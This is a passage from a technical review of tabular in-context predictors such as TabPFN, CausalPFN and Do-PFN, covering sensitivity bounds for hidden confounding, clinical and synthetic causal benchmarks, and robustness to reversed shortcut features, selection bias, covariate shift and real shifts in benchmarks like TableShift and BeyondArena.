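The data do rule out some effects. Of the 1,000 patients, 250 were treated and recovered. If everyone had been treated, at least these 250 would have recovered, and at most these plus all 500 untreated patients, so the recovery rate would be between 25 and 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, it would be between 35 and 85 per cent if nobody were treated. The effect of treatment therefore lies between 25 − 85 = −60 and 75 − 35 = 40 percentage points. These limits are called worst-case or Manski bounds, and for a yes-or-no outcome they always span 100 points and include zero.

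Narrower bounds require an assumption about how strong the hidden confounding could be. A common one sets a limit on Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden variable can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. If Γ is assumed to be at most 2, knowing a patient's severity can at most double or halve those odds. In the example, the odds are 1 overall, 4 for severe cases and 1/4 for mild ones, so the true value of Γ is 4.

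To bound recovery if everyone were treated, one lets the treated patients stand for the whole population and gives each of them a weight w. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, give the permitted range:

$$p_t + \frac{1 - p_t}{\Gamma} \;\le\; w \;\le\; p_t + \Gamma\,(1 - p_t)$$

Here p_t is the share of patients who got treatment t, and the weights must average 1. With p_t = 0.5 and Γ = 2, they lie between 0.75 and 1.5. The upper bound on the effect then takes three steps:

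1. Recovery under treatment is highest if the treated patients who did not recover get the lowest weight. They make up 50 per cent of the treated, which shrinks to 50 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent, so 62.5 per cent recover.
2. Recovery without treatment is lowest if the untreated patients who did not recover get the highest weight. They make up 30 per cent of the untreated, which grows to 30 × 1.5 = 45 per cent, so 55 per cent recover.
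3. The largest possible effect is the difference, 62.5 − 55 = 7.5 points.

| Assumed limit Γ | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 50% | 70% | −20 |
| 2 | 37.5–62.5% | 55–77.5% | −40 to 7.5 |
| 4 | 31–69% | 44–81% | −50 to 25 |
| No limit | 25–75% | 35–85% | −60 to 40 |

The bounds for Γ = 4 include the true effect of 10 points, but the bounds for Γ = 2 do not, because the confounding is stronger than that. Γ cannot be estimated from the data, but an analyst can find the value at which a conclusion fails. Here that value is 1.67, where the upper bound reaches zero. So anyone who uses this table to claim that the drug is harmful must argue that no hidden variable changes the odds of treatment by more than about two thirds.

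Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a PFN to predict such bounds. Given a table, a patient's features, a treatment and a value of Γ, the network returns one probability distribution for the lower bound on that patient's expected outcome and another for the upper bound. They considered having the network predict the outcome itself and reporting a range around it, as Do-PFN does, but rejected this because the data determine only the two bounds, and any preference for values between them would come entirely from the generator.

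Training such a network is harder than training Do-PFN, because a generator can simulate an intervention directly but bounds have to be calculated. For each simulated process, Javurek and colleagues search for changes to the hidden variable's distribution that make the expected outcome as high or as low as possible, with a penalty for exceeding the permitted confounding. Varying the penalty gives the bounds for a range of Γ, and the same procedure works for several definitions of confounding strength. Once trained, the network returns bounds orders of magnitude faster than methods that solve a new optimisation problem for every patient and every Γ.

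In the first outside test, Jung and colleagues compared the PFN with two other methods on 40 simulated datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, for values of Γ from 1 to 5. The PFN's error rose steadily with Γ, while the errors of the other two fell. One of those two, a conventional statistical procedure that used TabPFN for its predictions, estimated the bounds most accurately at every Γ. The test put the PFN at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to compress 50 features into 10 before using it.

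### A clinical test without hidden confounding

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) tested CausalPFN under conditions that should have suited it. They simulated patients from two real datasets and gave the methods every confounder. In one scenario, the true effect of a surgical cut in the bile duct area on pancreatitis was 6.2 points. In the other, the true effect of chemotherapy on death or relapse after breast cancer was 10.1 points. They drew 1,000 datasets for each combination of scenario and sample size and counted how often each method's 95 per cent interval contained the true effect.

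| Method, with 1,000 patients | Pancreatitis scenario | Breast cancer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 54.3% | 67.6% |
| Logistic regression with adjustment | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| XGBoost with adjustment | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| TabPFN with adjustment | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| TabPFN with weighting | 95.2% | 91.1% |

The adjustment methods predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, then average the differences. The weighting method gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them.

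CausalPFN's figures were low because its intervals were too narrow and its estimates were biased. Even after the researchers corrected for its average error, the intervals contained the truth only 84 and 74 per cent of the time. In the pancreatitis scenario, the plain difference between treated and untreated patients was off by 6.0 points on average and CausalPFN was off by 3.1, so it removed only about half of the confounding. This bias was the same with 200 patients as with 1,000, so larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value and coverage fell from 76 to 54 per cent.

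These results contradict the claim by Balazadeh and colleagues that CausalPFN provides calibrated uncertainty, at least for data of this kind. The scenarios contained only yes-or-no variables, which may be rare in CausalPFN's training tables. In the breast cancer scenario, CausalPFN's estimates were about as accurate as XGBoost's. It also took 9 seconds, while TabPFN with adjustment took more than four and a half hours, mostly because Mourao and colleagues had to rerun TabPFN 599 times for each interval. They could not include Do-PFN because it handles only continuous outcomes.

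### Confounding that differs from the training tables

Jung and colleagues also built a benchmark called CausalIDView, which addresses robustness more directly. They simulated 40 populations and gave the models several versions of each, with the same patients and effects but different recorded variables. The effects average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Predicting no effect for anyone therefore gives a mean squared error of about 0.5, and predicting the true average for everyone gives about 0.25.

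| Recorded besides the ordinary features | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM | TabPFN-3.5 with an explicit causal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The confounder | 0.208 | 0.360 | 0.233 | 0.143 |
| An intermediate variable | 0.485 | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.154 |
| An instrument | 0.518 | 0.371 | 0.258 | 0.336 |

By these measures, the networks trained on simulated interventions learned little about which patients benefit most. CausalFM's front-door network did worse than predicting no effect, although it had scored best in its developers' own front-door test. CausalFM's error in the instrument test was close to the error from predicting the average effect for everyone, and it barely changed when the researchers made the instrument much weaker, so the network may have made little use of the instrument. The researchers withheld the intermediate variable from CausalPFN and Do-PFN because treating it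 as an ordinary feature would hide the effect that passes through it.

When the researchers removed the confounder from the table, the errors of CausalPFN and the TabPFN methods rose sharply, while those of Do-PFN and CausalFM changed less. The same happened on a dataset that combines real records from an infant health program with simulated outcomes, after the researchers removed the mother's marital status. This does not establish that training on hidden confounding made Do-PFN robust, because CausalFM's errors also changed little, and its back-door generator contains no hidden confounding. Do-PFN may have lost little because it made little use of the confounder in the first place. Its error was already well above CausalPFN's when the confounder was visible.

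Two further tests by Jung and colleagues support the same conclusion. The first reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome without changing the treatment's effect, so a good model's estimates should have stayed the same, but CausalPFN's changed considerably. The second doubled the true effect, and Do-PFN's estimates did not change to match. A model that always returned the same number would pass the first test and fail the second, so stable estimates are evidence of robustness only if they also change when the true effect does.

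These predictors can also be tested on data from real randomised trials, without simulation. A treatment cannot affect anything measured before it began, so its true effect on those measurements is zero. In an Illinois trial of bonuses for unemployed people who found work, Do-PFN's estimate of the average effect on earlier earnings was typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with about 0.03 for CausalPFN and 0.02 for CausalFM.

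Do-PFN also did poorly on unfamiliar functions. In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, TabPFN-CFM, on more varied tables with hidden confounding. They tested several models on 500 datasets whose variables depended on each other through wave-like functions absent from TabPFN-CFM's training data.

| Model | Error on ordinary outcomes | Error on outcomes of interventions | Increase |
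|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, treatment as a column | 0.565 | 0.888 | 0.323 |
| Do-PFN | 0.782 | 0.966 | 0.184 |
| TabPFN-CFM | 0.537 | 0.765 | 0.228 |

Do-PFN's predictions worsened the least when the task changed from ordinary outcomes to outcomes under interventions, which fits its training target, but its predictions of ordinary outcomes were so poor that plain TabPFN beat it on both tasks. TabPFN-CFM predicted well and worsened less than TabPFN. It also indicated which pairs of variables shared a hidden cause, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for FCI, a standard method for this task. Zhu and colleagues changed the functions but did not report separate results for confounding that was stronger or more frequent than in training. TabPFN-CFM differs from Do-PFN in its architecture as well as its generator.

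In CausalIDView, the best results mostly came from using TabPFN-3.5 to predict ordinary quantities, such as the chance of treatment or the expected outcome, and then converting them into an effect with a formula chosen by the researchers. This method had the lowest error when the table contained the confounder, an intermediate variable or two noisy measurements of the confounder. But the formula for instruments divides by the instrument's influence on treatment, so when that influence was very weak, the average squared error rose to 19 million, while CausalFM's stayed at 0.25.

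## Stress tests of models whose generators contain no deliberate shift

Until recently, TabPFN learned only from SCM tables whose support and query rows come from one process. Liu, Khalil and Goel argue that this training might still make it less reliant on misleading relations, because a generator based on SCMs grounds the model in stable causal ones. In their own test, when a misleading feature reversed, TabPFN beat a random forest on two of four datasets and lost on the other two, once by 35 points. TabPFN's training also gives little reason to expect it to prefer causes.

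### Why SCM training does not create a preference for causes

There is some reason to expect models trained on data from structural causal models (SCMs) to handle distribution shift. Hollmann and colleagues cited research linking causal knowledge to better out-of-distribution generalization when they chose SCMs for the first TabPFN. But a feature in their synthetic tables can also be an effect of the label, and such a feature predicts the label equally well in the support and query rows because the same equations generate both.

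Suppose a dataset records workers' exposure to dust and their reading on a breathing test, and the label is lung damage. Damage equals exposure plus noise with variance 1, and the reading equals damage plus noise with variance 0.25. The reading is an effect of the damage, but it predicts damage more precisely than exposure, the cause, does. The best prediction therefore gives the reading a weight of 0.8 and exposure a weight of 0.2. The table shows the mean squared error of that prediction and of one that uses only exposure.

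| Change in the query rows | Cause only | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The test device reads 2 units too high | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| A new pollutant adds 2 units of damage at any exposure | 5.00 | 0.36 |

Ordinary SCM training contains only the situation in the first row, so the loss rewards relying heavily on the effect. The last row also shows that preferring causes doesn't protect against every shift, because it helps if the link from label to effect changes but hurts if the link from cause to label changes.

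The support rows may not even be enough to identify which column is the cause. If all three variables are normally distributed, a reversed chain, from reading to damage to exposure, can produce exactly the same data.

A network can also represent causal structure without favoring causes as predictors. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct causal graphs from the activations of TabPFN's second version and found the relevant information concentrated in the middle layers. Information about the graph helps a network combine the columns, and in the example it would lead to the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

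Training of this kind should therefore produce a predictor that uses each column according to how much it helps in the support rows. That is enough to deal with useless columns and noisy labels, because the support rows show which columns are useless. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found TabPFN robust to irrelevant and correlated features and attributes this to the SCM generator and the transformer architecture together. In their study of TabPFN for statisticians, Zhang, Tan and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the training labels in two simulations, and TabPFN still came close to the best possible classifier with at least 5,000 rows. Using columns this way does not protect against a shortcut that reverses, because nothing in the support rows indicates the reversal.

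### An artificial feature that reverses

Liu, Khalil and Goel tested this problem directly on four datasets common in fairness research. The models had to predict heart disease (Heart), acceptance of a bank's offer (Bank), passing the US bar exam (Law) and an income above $50,000 (Adult). The researchers added one artificial feature to each dataset. Its mean for rows with positive labels was 1 in the training data and −1 in the test data, while its mean for rows with negative labels was 0 in both.

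TabPFN received up to 5,000 training rows as support rows, and the results are averages over five runs. The third column gives TabPFN's accuracy without the artificial feature. For Law and Adult, this figure comes from samples of 500 training rows.

| Dataset | Positive labels | TabPFN, no artificial feature | TabPFN, after reversal | Random forest, after reversal | Neural network, after reversal | Logistic regression, after reversal |
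|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | – | 96% | 87% | 68% | 54% | 49% |
| Bank | 9.6% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 93% | 90% |
| Adult | 23.9% | 86% | 75% | 77% | 74% | 74% |
| Law | 89.0% | 90% | 21% | 56% | 23% | 19% |

The shares of positive labels for Adult and Law come from *Reranking individuals* (2024). The share for Bank comes from the data repository OpenML, on the assumption that Bank is the table of 5,000 personal-loan customers listed there. The researchers fine-tuned TabPFN on each dataset, and every score stayed within one point of the original model's.

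Liu, Khalil and Goel conclude that causal pretraining "effectively mitigates spurious statistical shortcuts". The results on the Heart and Bank datasets fit this conclusion, but those on Adult and Law do not. Across all four datasets, the random forest averaged 74 per cent and TabPFN averaged 70 per cent.

### What the Law result means

The researchers call the Law result anomalous and attribute it to extreme imbalance in the labels and in attributes such as race and sex, which may encourage models to rely on proxies. But the artificial feature depends only on the label, so the collapse can be explained without race or sex, even though race is related to the label in these data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 92 per cent of white students passed the exam, compared with 72 per cent of the others.

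The label imbalance matters because the reversal changes only the rows with positive labels, which make up 89 per cent of Law and less than 10 per cent of Bank. If the researchers had coded failing the exam as the positive label, the same procedure would have altered only 11 per cent of the Law rows. Even a model that relied entirely on the artificial feature would then have stayed right about most of the unaltered rows.

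TabPFN's accuracy on Law shows how far it followed the feature. An accuracy of 21 per cent means it predicted failure for 76 to 89 per cent of the students who passed, depending on its accuracy on those who failed. For the random forest, the range is 37 to 49 per cent.

The reversal also has a larger effect than a simple change of sign would suggest. If the feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 (it is unclear from the paper whether 0.5 is the standard deviation or the variance), a value z adds 4z − 2 to the log-odds of a positive label. A typical positive training row has z = 1, which adds 2, giving odds of about 7 to 1 in favor. After the reversal, a typical positive row has z = −1. A predictor that still followed the training pattern would subtract 6, giving odds of about 400 to 1 against the true label.

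In the Law dataset, the odds of passing are 8 to 1 before looking at any feature, so the remaining columns would have to favor passing by another 50 to 1, and they are far too weak for that. Without the artificial feature, TabPFN's accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for predicting that everyone passes.

Bank is the opposite case, since its ordinary columns alone give 99 per cent accuracy. TabPFN's three-point lead over the random forest understates the difference between them. With an error rate of 3 per cent, TabPFN must have found at least two thirds of the customers who accepted the offer, while the random forest's error rate implies only that it found at least 38 per cent. Logistic regression did no better than predicting a refusal for everyone.

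TabPFN's 75 per cent accuracy on Adult is slightly below the 76 per cent that comes from always predicting a low income. None of the models clearly beat this baseline, so the reversal removed all the accuracy they had gained from the real columns.

The Heart result, TabPFN's largest success, may be flawed. The paper lists the dataset at 303 rows, but another of its experiments uses 500-row subsets of it. Either the dataset was larger than stated or some rows occurred more than once. If copies of the same patient were in both the training and test rows, a flexible model could match test rows to their copies using the other columns, without relying on the artificial feature. Duplicates would also help explain why TabPFN reached 96 per cent without that feature when logistic regression reached 84.

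Even where TabPFN did better, the comparison cannot show that SCM training was the reason. The study includes no in-context predictor trained on tables without causal structure, and the conventional models had fixed settings, such as 50 shallow trees for the random forest. TabPFN may have extracted more information from the real columns. The random forest's result on Law also suggests that something other than causal training can help, since the forest had none. Random forests usually let each split choose from only some of the columns, so some trees make little use of any given feature, which may have protected the forest here.

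The fairness scores after the reversal are also hard to interpret. On Law, the share of predicted passes differed between groups by 0.04 for TabPFN and 0.16 for the random forest. TabPFN's gap is smaller because it predicts failure for nearly everyone, which leaves the groups with similar predicted pass rates.

### Reliance in proportion to strength

The pattern across the four datasets, with resistance where the real columns are strong and collapse where they are weak, also appears in a more controlled test. In the simulated hospital data described earlier, Vlontzos and colleagues varied how strongly the equipment artefact and the patient's true state each correlated with the outcome. They compared TabPFN with ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights towards zero. For ridge regression, they derived a formula for the ratio of reliance on the artefact to reliance on the true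 state:

$$\text{ratio} = \kappa\,\frac{(1 + \lambda)\,\alpha^2 \rho_S}{(\alpha^2 + \lambda)\,\rho_C}$$

Here ρ_S is the artefact's correlation with the outcome, ρ_C is the true state's correlation with the outcome, α is the scale of the artefact columns, and λ is the shrinkage strength. The factor κ depends on how much the artefact differs between hospitals, and was about 1.5 in the experiments. With α = 1, ρ_S = 0.7 and ρ_C = 0.3, the formula gives 3.5, and the measured ratio for ridge regression was 3.6.

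The formula does not cover TabPFN, but TabPFN behaved similarly. At α = 1, its reliance ratio had a correlation of 0.98 with ρ_S/ρ_C, as expected of a predictor that weights columns by their usefulness in the support rows and gives causes no extra weight.

In a typical setting, TabPFN relied slightly less on the artefact than ridge regression. It relied on the artefact more than ridge regression in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly those where the artefact was strong and the true state weak. One of these, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.3, produced the ratio of 5.8 reported earlier. Adding support rows increased TabPFN's reliance on a strong artefact, but reduced the ratio from 0.86 to 0.60 when the artefact was the weaker signal.

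In one setting, TabPFN had a higher ratio than ridge regression (5.8 versus 3.6) but a lower error in new hospitals (3.5 versus 5.1). This is probably because TabPFN's predictions tend to level off outside the range of its support rows, while ridge regression extends a straight line to artefact values that were not in its training data.

The Waterbirds experiments fit the same account, since the background did little harm there until researchers made it a stronger signal than the bird.

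### Removing people from the support rows

In their second test, Liu, Khalil and Goel simulated selection bias, which arises when some kinds of people are less likely to be included in a dataset. They removed 70 per cent of the rows from one subgroup of each table, such as women with high cholesterol in Heart and minority students with high admission-test scores in Law. They then trained each model on 500 of the remaining rows and compared it with one trained on 500 rows without this selection.

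The paper calls this covariate shift, but it also states that a row's chance of inclusion depends on the outcome, and selection by outcome changes the relation between features and label. Suppose 40 of 100 women who work long hours have a high income. If 70 per cent of all these women drop out at random, 40 per cent of those who remain still have a high income, and the change is a true covariate shift. If only 70 per cent of the high earners drop out, 12 high earners and 60 others remain, and the share falls to 17 per cent. In general, for people with the same features,

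$$\text{odds in the table} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{P(\text{included} \mid \text{positive})}{P(\text{included} \mid \text{negative})}$$

The second factor is 0.3 here. The support rows contain no evidence of this factor, so even an exact Bayesian predictor would be wrong unless its generator included this kind of selection. The paper describes the subgroups briefly and only by their features, so it is unclear how much each table departed from pure covariate shift.

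The table gives accuracy and the equalized-odds gap (zero is best), which measures how much predictions differ between groups among people with the same true label.

| Dataset | Training rows | TabPFN accuracy | Random forest accuracy | TabPFN gap | Random forest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Unbiased | 98% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Heart | Biased | 97% | 93% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Bank | Unbiased | 99% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
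| Bank | Biased | 99% | 97% | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Law | Unbiased | 90% | 91% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Law | Biased | 89% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Adult | Unbiased | 86% | 86% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Adult | Biased | 81% | 81% | 0.34 | 0.33 |

TabPFN's accuracy fell by at most one point on three datasets and by five points on Adult, where the random forest also lost five and logistic regression lost only two. Accuracy is a weak measure on Law because predicting a pass for everyone would score about as well. TabPFN was slightly more stable than the random forest on some datasets, but it was not consistently robust.

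The fairness results are mixed. The selection made TabPFN's gap larger on Heart and Adult but smaller on Bank and Law. According to the paper's text, TabPFN had the lowest gap on Law, but the paper's own figures are lower for the random forest (0.23) and logistic regression (0.27) than for TabPFN (0.33). The gaps also depend heavily on the sample. With the full Bank data, TabPFN's gaps for the two sensitive attributes were 0.09 and 0.14, but with 500 unbiased rows the average was 0.49.

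Liu, Khalil and Goel conclude that causal pretraining does little or nothing for fairness under this kind of selection, possibly because it cannot make up for data missing from a subgroup. Their figures support this conclusion better than the one about shortcuts.

### True covariate shift

Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested TabPFN's second version under covariate shift in the strict sense. They simulated tables with one feature between 0 and 1. Five sixths of the support rows fell in the lower half of that range, and five sixths of the query rows fell in the upper half. The label followed one of five curves, plus noise with variance 1, and the curve was the same for support and query rows.

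TabPFN received between 500 and 1,100 support rows and no information about the shift. Its main competitor was pseudo-labelling, a method that K. Wang designed for this problem. It uses kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve and has a setting that controls how smooth the curve is. The method chooses that setting for the new population as follows:

1. Fit a curve to half of the support rows and use it to give provisional labels to unlabelled rows from the new population.
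2. Fit several curves of different smoothness to the other half.
3. Keep the curve that best matches the provisional labels.

TabPFN had lower error than pseudo-labelling on four of the five curves. With 800 or more support rows, it also matched or beat a version of pseudo-labelling that used the true curve in place of the provisional labels. This agrees with the theory for linear tasks, in which a good Bayesian predictor needs no correction for covariate shift. TabPFN had one advantage unrelated to shift, which is that it used all the support rows at once, while pseudo-labelling fits each curve to only half of them.

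TabPFN lost on the curve |x − 1/2| − 1/2, a shallow V. The study does not explain why, but TabPFN may have treated the signal as noise, since the V accounts for only 2 per cent of the label's variance. The cosine curve in the same test accounts for 33 per cent. In a separate experiment with 11 data points, TabPFN predicted a constant for a zigzag line that a Gaussian process roughly followed.

The shift in these simulations was moderate. Even the smallest tables had about 83 support rows in the upper half, so TabPFN never had to predict for a region without data.

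The researchers also used two real datasets, one on the noise of aircraft wing sections (Airfoil) and one on the strength of concrete. They set aside 30 per cent of the rows for testing and resampled them so that rows with certain feature values came up more often. The resampling depended only on the features, so this too was a true covariate shift. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over ten repetitions.

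| Dataset and shift | TabPFN | XGBoost | XGBoost, weighted for the shift | Pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil, all features | 3.1 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| Airfoil, two features | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Concrete, all features | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 97.2 |
| Concrete, one feature | 5.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 120.6 |

TabPFN was the most accurate in every case, but its lead may have little to do with the shift. Giving more weight to training rows that resemble the new population improved XGBoost only slightly on Concrete and not at all on Airfoil. The study also does not report errors on unshifted test rows, so how much the shift changed each model's error is unknown.

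The test sets resampled to shift all features may also have consisted largely of copies of a few rows. In the Concrete dataset, a row one standard deviation from the mean in the favored direction on all eight features was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as an average row.

Predictions outside the range of the support rows were much worse. Zhang, Tan and colleagues gave TabPFN points from the curve y = x² between x = −1 and x = 1. Its predictions beyond that range stayed near the last observed value, although the true value at x = 4.5 is about 20. Its uncertainty did increase there. With 31 support rows, its 95 per cent intervals contained 68 per cent of the outcomes outside the range, compared with 8 per cent for a Gaussian process.

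A model can make errors even without a shift if a table is unlike those its generator produces. In a table with 100 features that all had the same effect on the label, TabPFN did much worse than least squares, and more rows did not help. The researchers suspect that its generator rarely produces tables in which so many features matter, but they could not check because the training tables are not public.

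## Benchmarks built from real shifts across time, places and groups

Most of the tests so far used artificial shifts: researchers reversed a column, removed people or resampled rows. These tests can show which columns a predictor uses, but not how badly predictors fail when a real population changes. To measure that, researchers split real tables by year, region, school or patient and test predictors on the part they held back. Such benchmarks are still less common than ordinary ones. *TabArena* (2025), a standard benchmark for tabular prediction, covered only i.i.d. data in its first version and left temporal, grouped and shifted data for later.

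### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) provides the most widely used collection of real shifts. It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with part of the population held out for testing. The table shows some of the tasks and the shift gap of the best tuned tree ensemble on each.

| Prediction | What differs between training and test rows | Shift gap in accuracy, points |
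|---|---|---|
| A student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| A home-equity loan is repaid (HELOC) | Risk level estimated by a third party | 22.6 |
| A low-income person has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| A child has a high blood lead level | Household poverty | 5.1 |
| A person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| A person voted in a presidential election | Region of the US | 2.6 |

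Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned tree ensembles had a statistically significant gap, so their collection does not show how often real shifts do harm. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points in five of the 14 shifts that Nguyen and colleagues collected, and rose in two. On the Adult income data, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the shifted rows.

Across 19 methods and all 15 tasks, accuracy on ordinary test rows had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on shifted rows. Part of this correlation probably comes from differences in task difficulty, since an easy task tends to be easy on both kinds of rows. No method consistently beat the tree ensembles. The methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps between the two accuracies, but only because they did worse on ordinary rows.

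The gaps tended to be larger where the share of positive labels changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. A change in that share can lower accuracy by itself. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 per cent of the borrowers who repay and 60 per cent of those who default. If 80 per cent of borrowers repay, its accuracy is 84 per cent. If only 30 per cent repay, its accuracy is 69 per cent, even though it classifies each group as accurately as before. ROC-AUC would not change, because it depends only on how well the model ranks borrowers who repay above those who default. Gaps in accuracy are therefore not comparable with gaps in ROC-AUC.

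### A small gap is not a high score

The robust methods in TableShift illustrate a general problem with judging models by the shift gap. In the invented example below, model B has a much smaller gap than model A but makes 60 more errors per 1,000 shifted rows.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary rows | Accuracy, shifted rows | Shift gap | Errors per 1,000 shifted rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 200 |
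| B | 76% | 74% | 2 points | 260 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 500 |

Someone choosing a model for the shifted population should pick A. The gap is still useful because it shows how much the ordinary test overstated A's accuracy.

Neither number is enough to judge a training method. Suppose that ordinary models follow a line on which accuracy on shifted rows is 0.8 times accuracy on ordinary rows, plus 8 points. Model A lies on this line. Model B scores 76 per cent on ordinary rows, so its expected score on shifted rows is 68.8 per cent, but it scores 74. This would be some evidence that B relies less on whatever changed, even though A is the better model to use. Training on data from a generator with shortcuts or drift should therefore raise accuracy on shifted rows above what accuracy on ordinary rows predicts.

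### Nine in-context predictors on three tasks

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested recent in-context predictors on three of the TableShift tasks. The predictors were four versions of TabPFN (2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3), two versions of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM, all with default settings.

| Task | Support rows | Ordinary test rows | Shifted test rows |
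|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Childhood lead | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Voting | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

The shift gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC. They were largest for childhood lead, where the models were tested on households at a different poverty level, and smallest for voting, where the models were tested on the southern states. TabFM and LimiX needed too much computation for the voting data, so their results cover only two tasks.

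Loza and colleagues conclude that models that score higher on ordinary rows also tend to score higher on shifted rows, as in TableShift. HELOC is an exception. The models all scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on its ordinary rows, and the two versions of TabICL scored best on its shifted rows despite middling scores on the ordinary ones. But 278 test rows are too few to rank models this close together. At a ROC-AUC of 0.72, the standard error is about 0.03 even if both classes are equally common, which is about half the largest gap in the study.

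The study also compares models by their pretraining data, which is more direct evidence about the role of the generator. The mean gap was 0.019 for the group labelled "real", 0.015 for "mixed" and 0.012 for "synthetic". Median ROC-AUC on shifted rows was slightly higher for "real", at about 0.78, than for "mixed" (about 0.775) or "synthetic" (about 0.77). The researchers infer that pretraining on real data improves scores but not robustness.

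The grouping does not support that inference. The "real" group consists of the four TabPFN versions and TabFM. TabPFN's second version was trained on artificial tables, and Nguyen and colleagues describe version 2.5 the same way. The study itself describes TabFM as trained on hundreds of millions of artificial tables. At least three of the five models are therefore misclassified. The "mixed" group contains only Mitra, which was also trained on artificial tables. They are "mixed" only because some come from SCMs and others from decision trees. In effect, the study compared TabPFN and TabFM with three other model families.

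The study's account of the gaps is also inconsistent. According to the text, every model did worse on shifted rows on every dataset, but the comparison by training data includes negative gaps, so some models did better. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 support rows, so it had less data than the others for childhood lead and voting, which could explain some of its weak results. The study does show that current in-context predictors lose some accuracy under real shifts.

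### When more old data makes predictions worse

For very large tables, it is less certain that accuracy on ordinary and shifted rows rises together. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) assembled eight large datasets for *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, including data on delivery times, flight delays, bank fraud and financial markets. Seven are split by time and one by search query. They increased the training data in steps from 10,000 rows to as many as ten million, while keeping the test rows fixed. They also held back rows from the training period to measure performance with and without the shift.

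Up to about a million rows, more data mostly improved predictions for both the training period and the shifted rows. Beyond that, when the researchers chose the settings of plain neural networks using rows from the training period, more data kept improving predictions for that period but worsened predictions for the shifted rows on several tasks. The same happened with LightGBM, but to a lesser degree. Choosing the settings on rows that resembled the shifted rows mostly prevented the decline.

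An in-context predictor has no such step by default, so practitioners usually add those more relevant rows to the support rows. Rubachev and colleagues found that this improved predictions, but under stronger shifts the predictions still got worse as more old rows were included. The predictor may be treating each old row as further evidence for a relation that has since changed. In the simulated hospital data described earlier, adding support rows also increased TabPFN's reliance on an equipment artefact.

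The decline varied by task and model. Kumo Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 benefited more consistently from extra support rows than TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 did, in some cases up to about a million rows.

### Temporal and grouped splits

The largest comparison of split types is BeyondArena, which *Beyond IID* introduced in June 2026. It has 142 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,128 candidates, and compares 11 models, three of which are in-context predictors (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). The curators chose each dataset's split to match its use. For example, random transactions are a suitable test for investigating past fraud, but blocking future fraud requires testing on later transactions. A grouped split keeps all rows from one patient, hospital or other unit together, so the test rows come from units absent from the support rows.

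The conventional models can appear with default settings, tuned, or tuned and combined into an ensemble. Over all datasets, the tuned and ensembled version of RealMLP, a neural network, had the highest Elo rating, at 1283, compared with 1224 for TabPFN-2.6 and 1205 for TabICLv2. Elo ratings come from pairwise comparisons, and a lead of 59 points corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of them. TabPFN-2.6 did not run on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, so the benchmark substituted the scores of a default random forest, which lowered its rating.

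The table below gives the results by split type. Its last two columns show how many places the best in-context predictor falls in a ranking of 28 entries, first for split type alone and then after adjusting for the dataset's size and column types.

| Split | Datasets | Best method | Pairs of methods that differ significantly | Places lost, unadjusted | Places lost, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
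| Random | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% | – | – |
| Temporal | 21 | RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 43.9% | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Grouped | 18 | RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 5.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 |

The apparent weakness of in-context predictors on temporal data comes mostly from table size. Of the temporal datasets, 57 per cent have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others, and the best in-context predictor ranks about 8 places lower on tables of that size, whatever the split. On smaller tables, in-context predictors remained competitive on temporal data. But the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted effect runs from a gain of 2.8 places to a loss of 3.1, so a moderate disadvantage is still possible.

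*Beyond IID* originally claimed that tree ensembles and conventional neural networks dominate on all non-i.i.d. data, according to the abstract quoted in its June announcement. The revised version limits this claim to grouped and large data.

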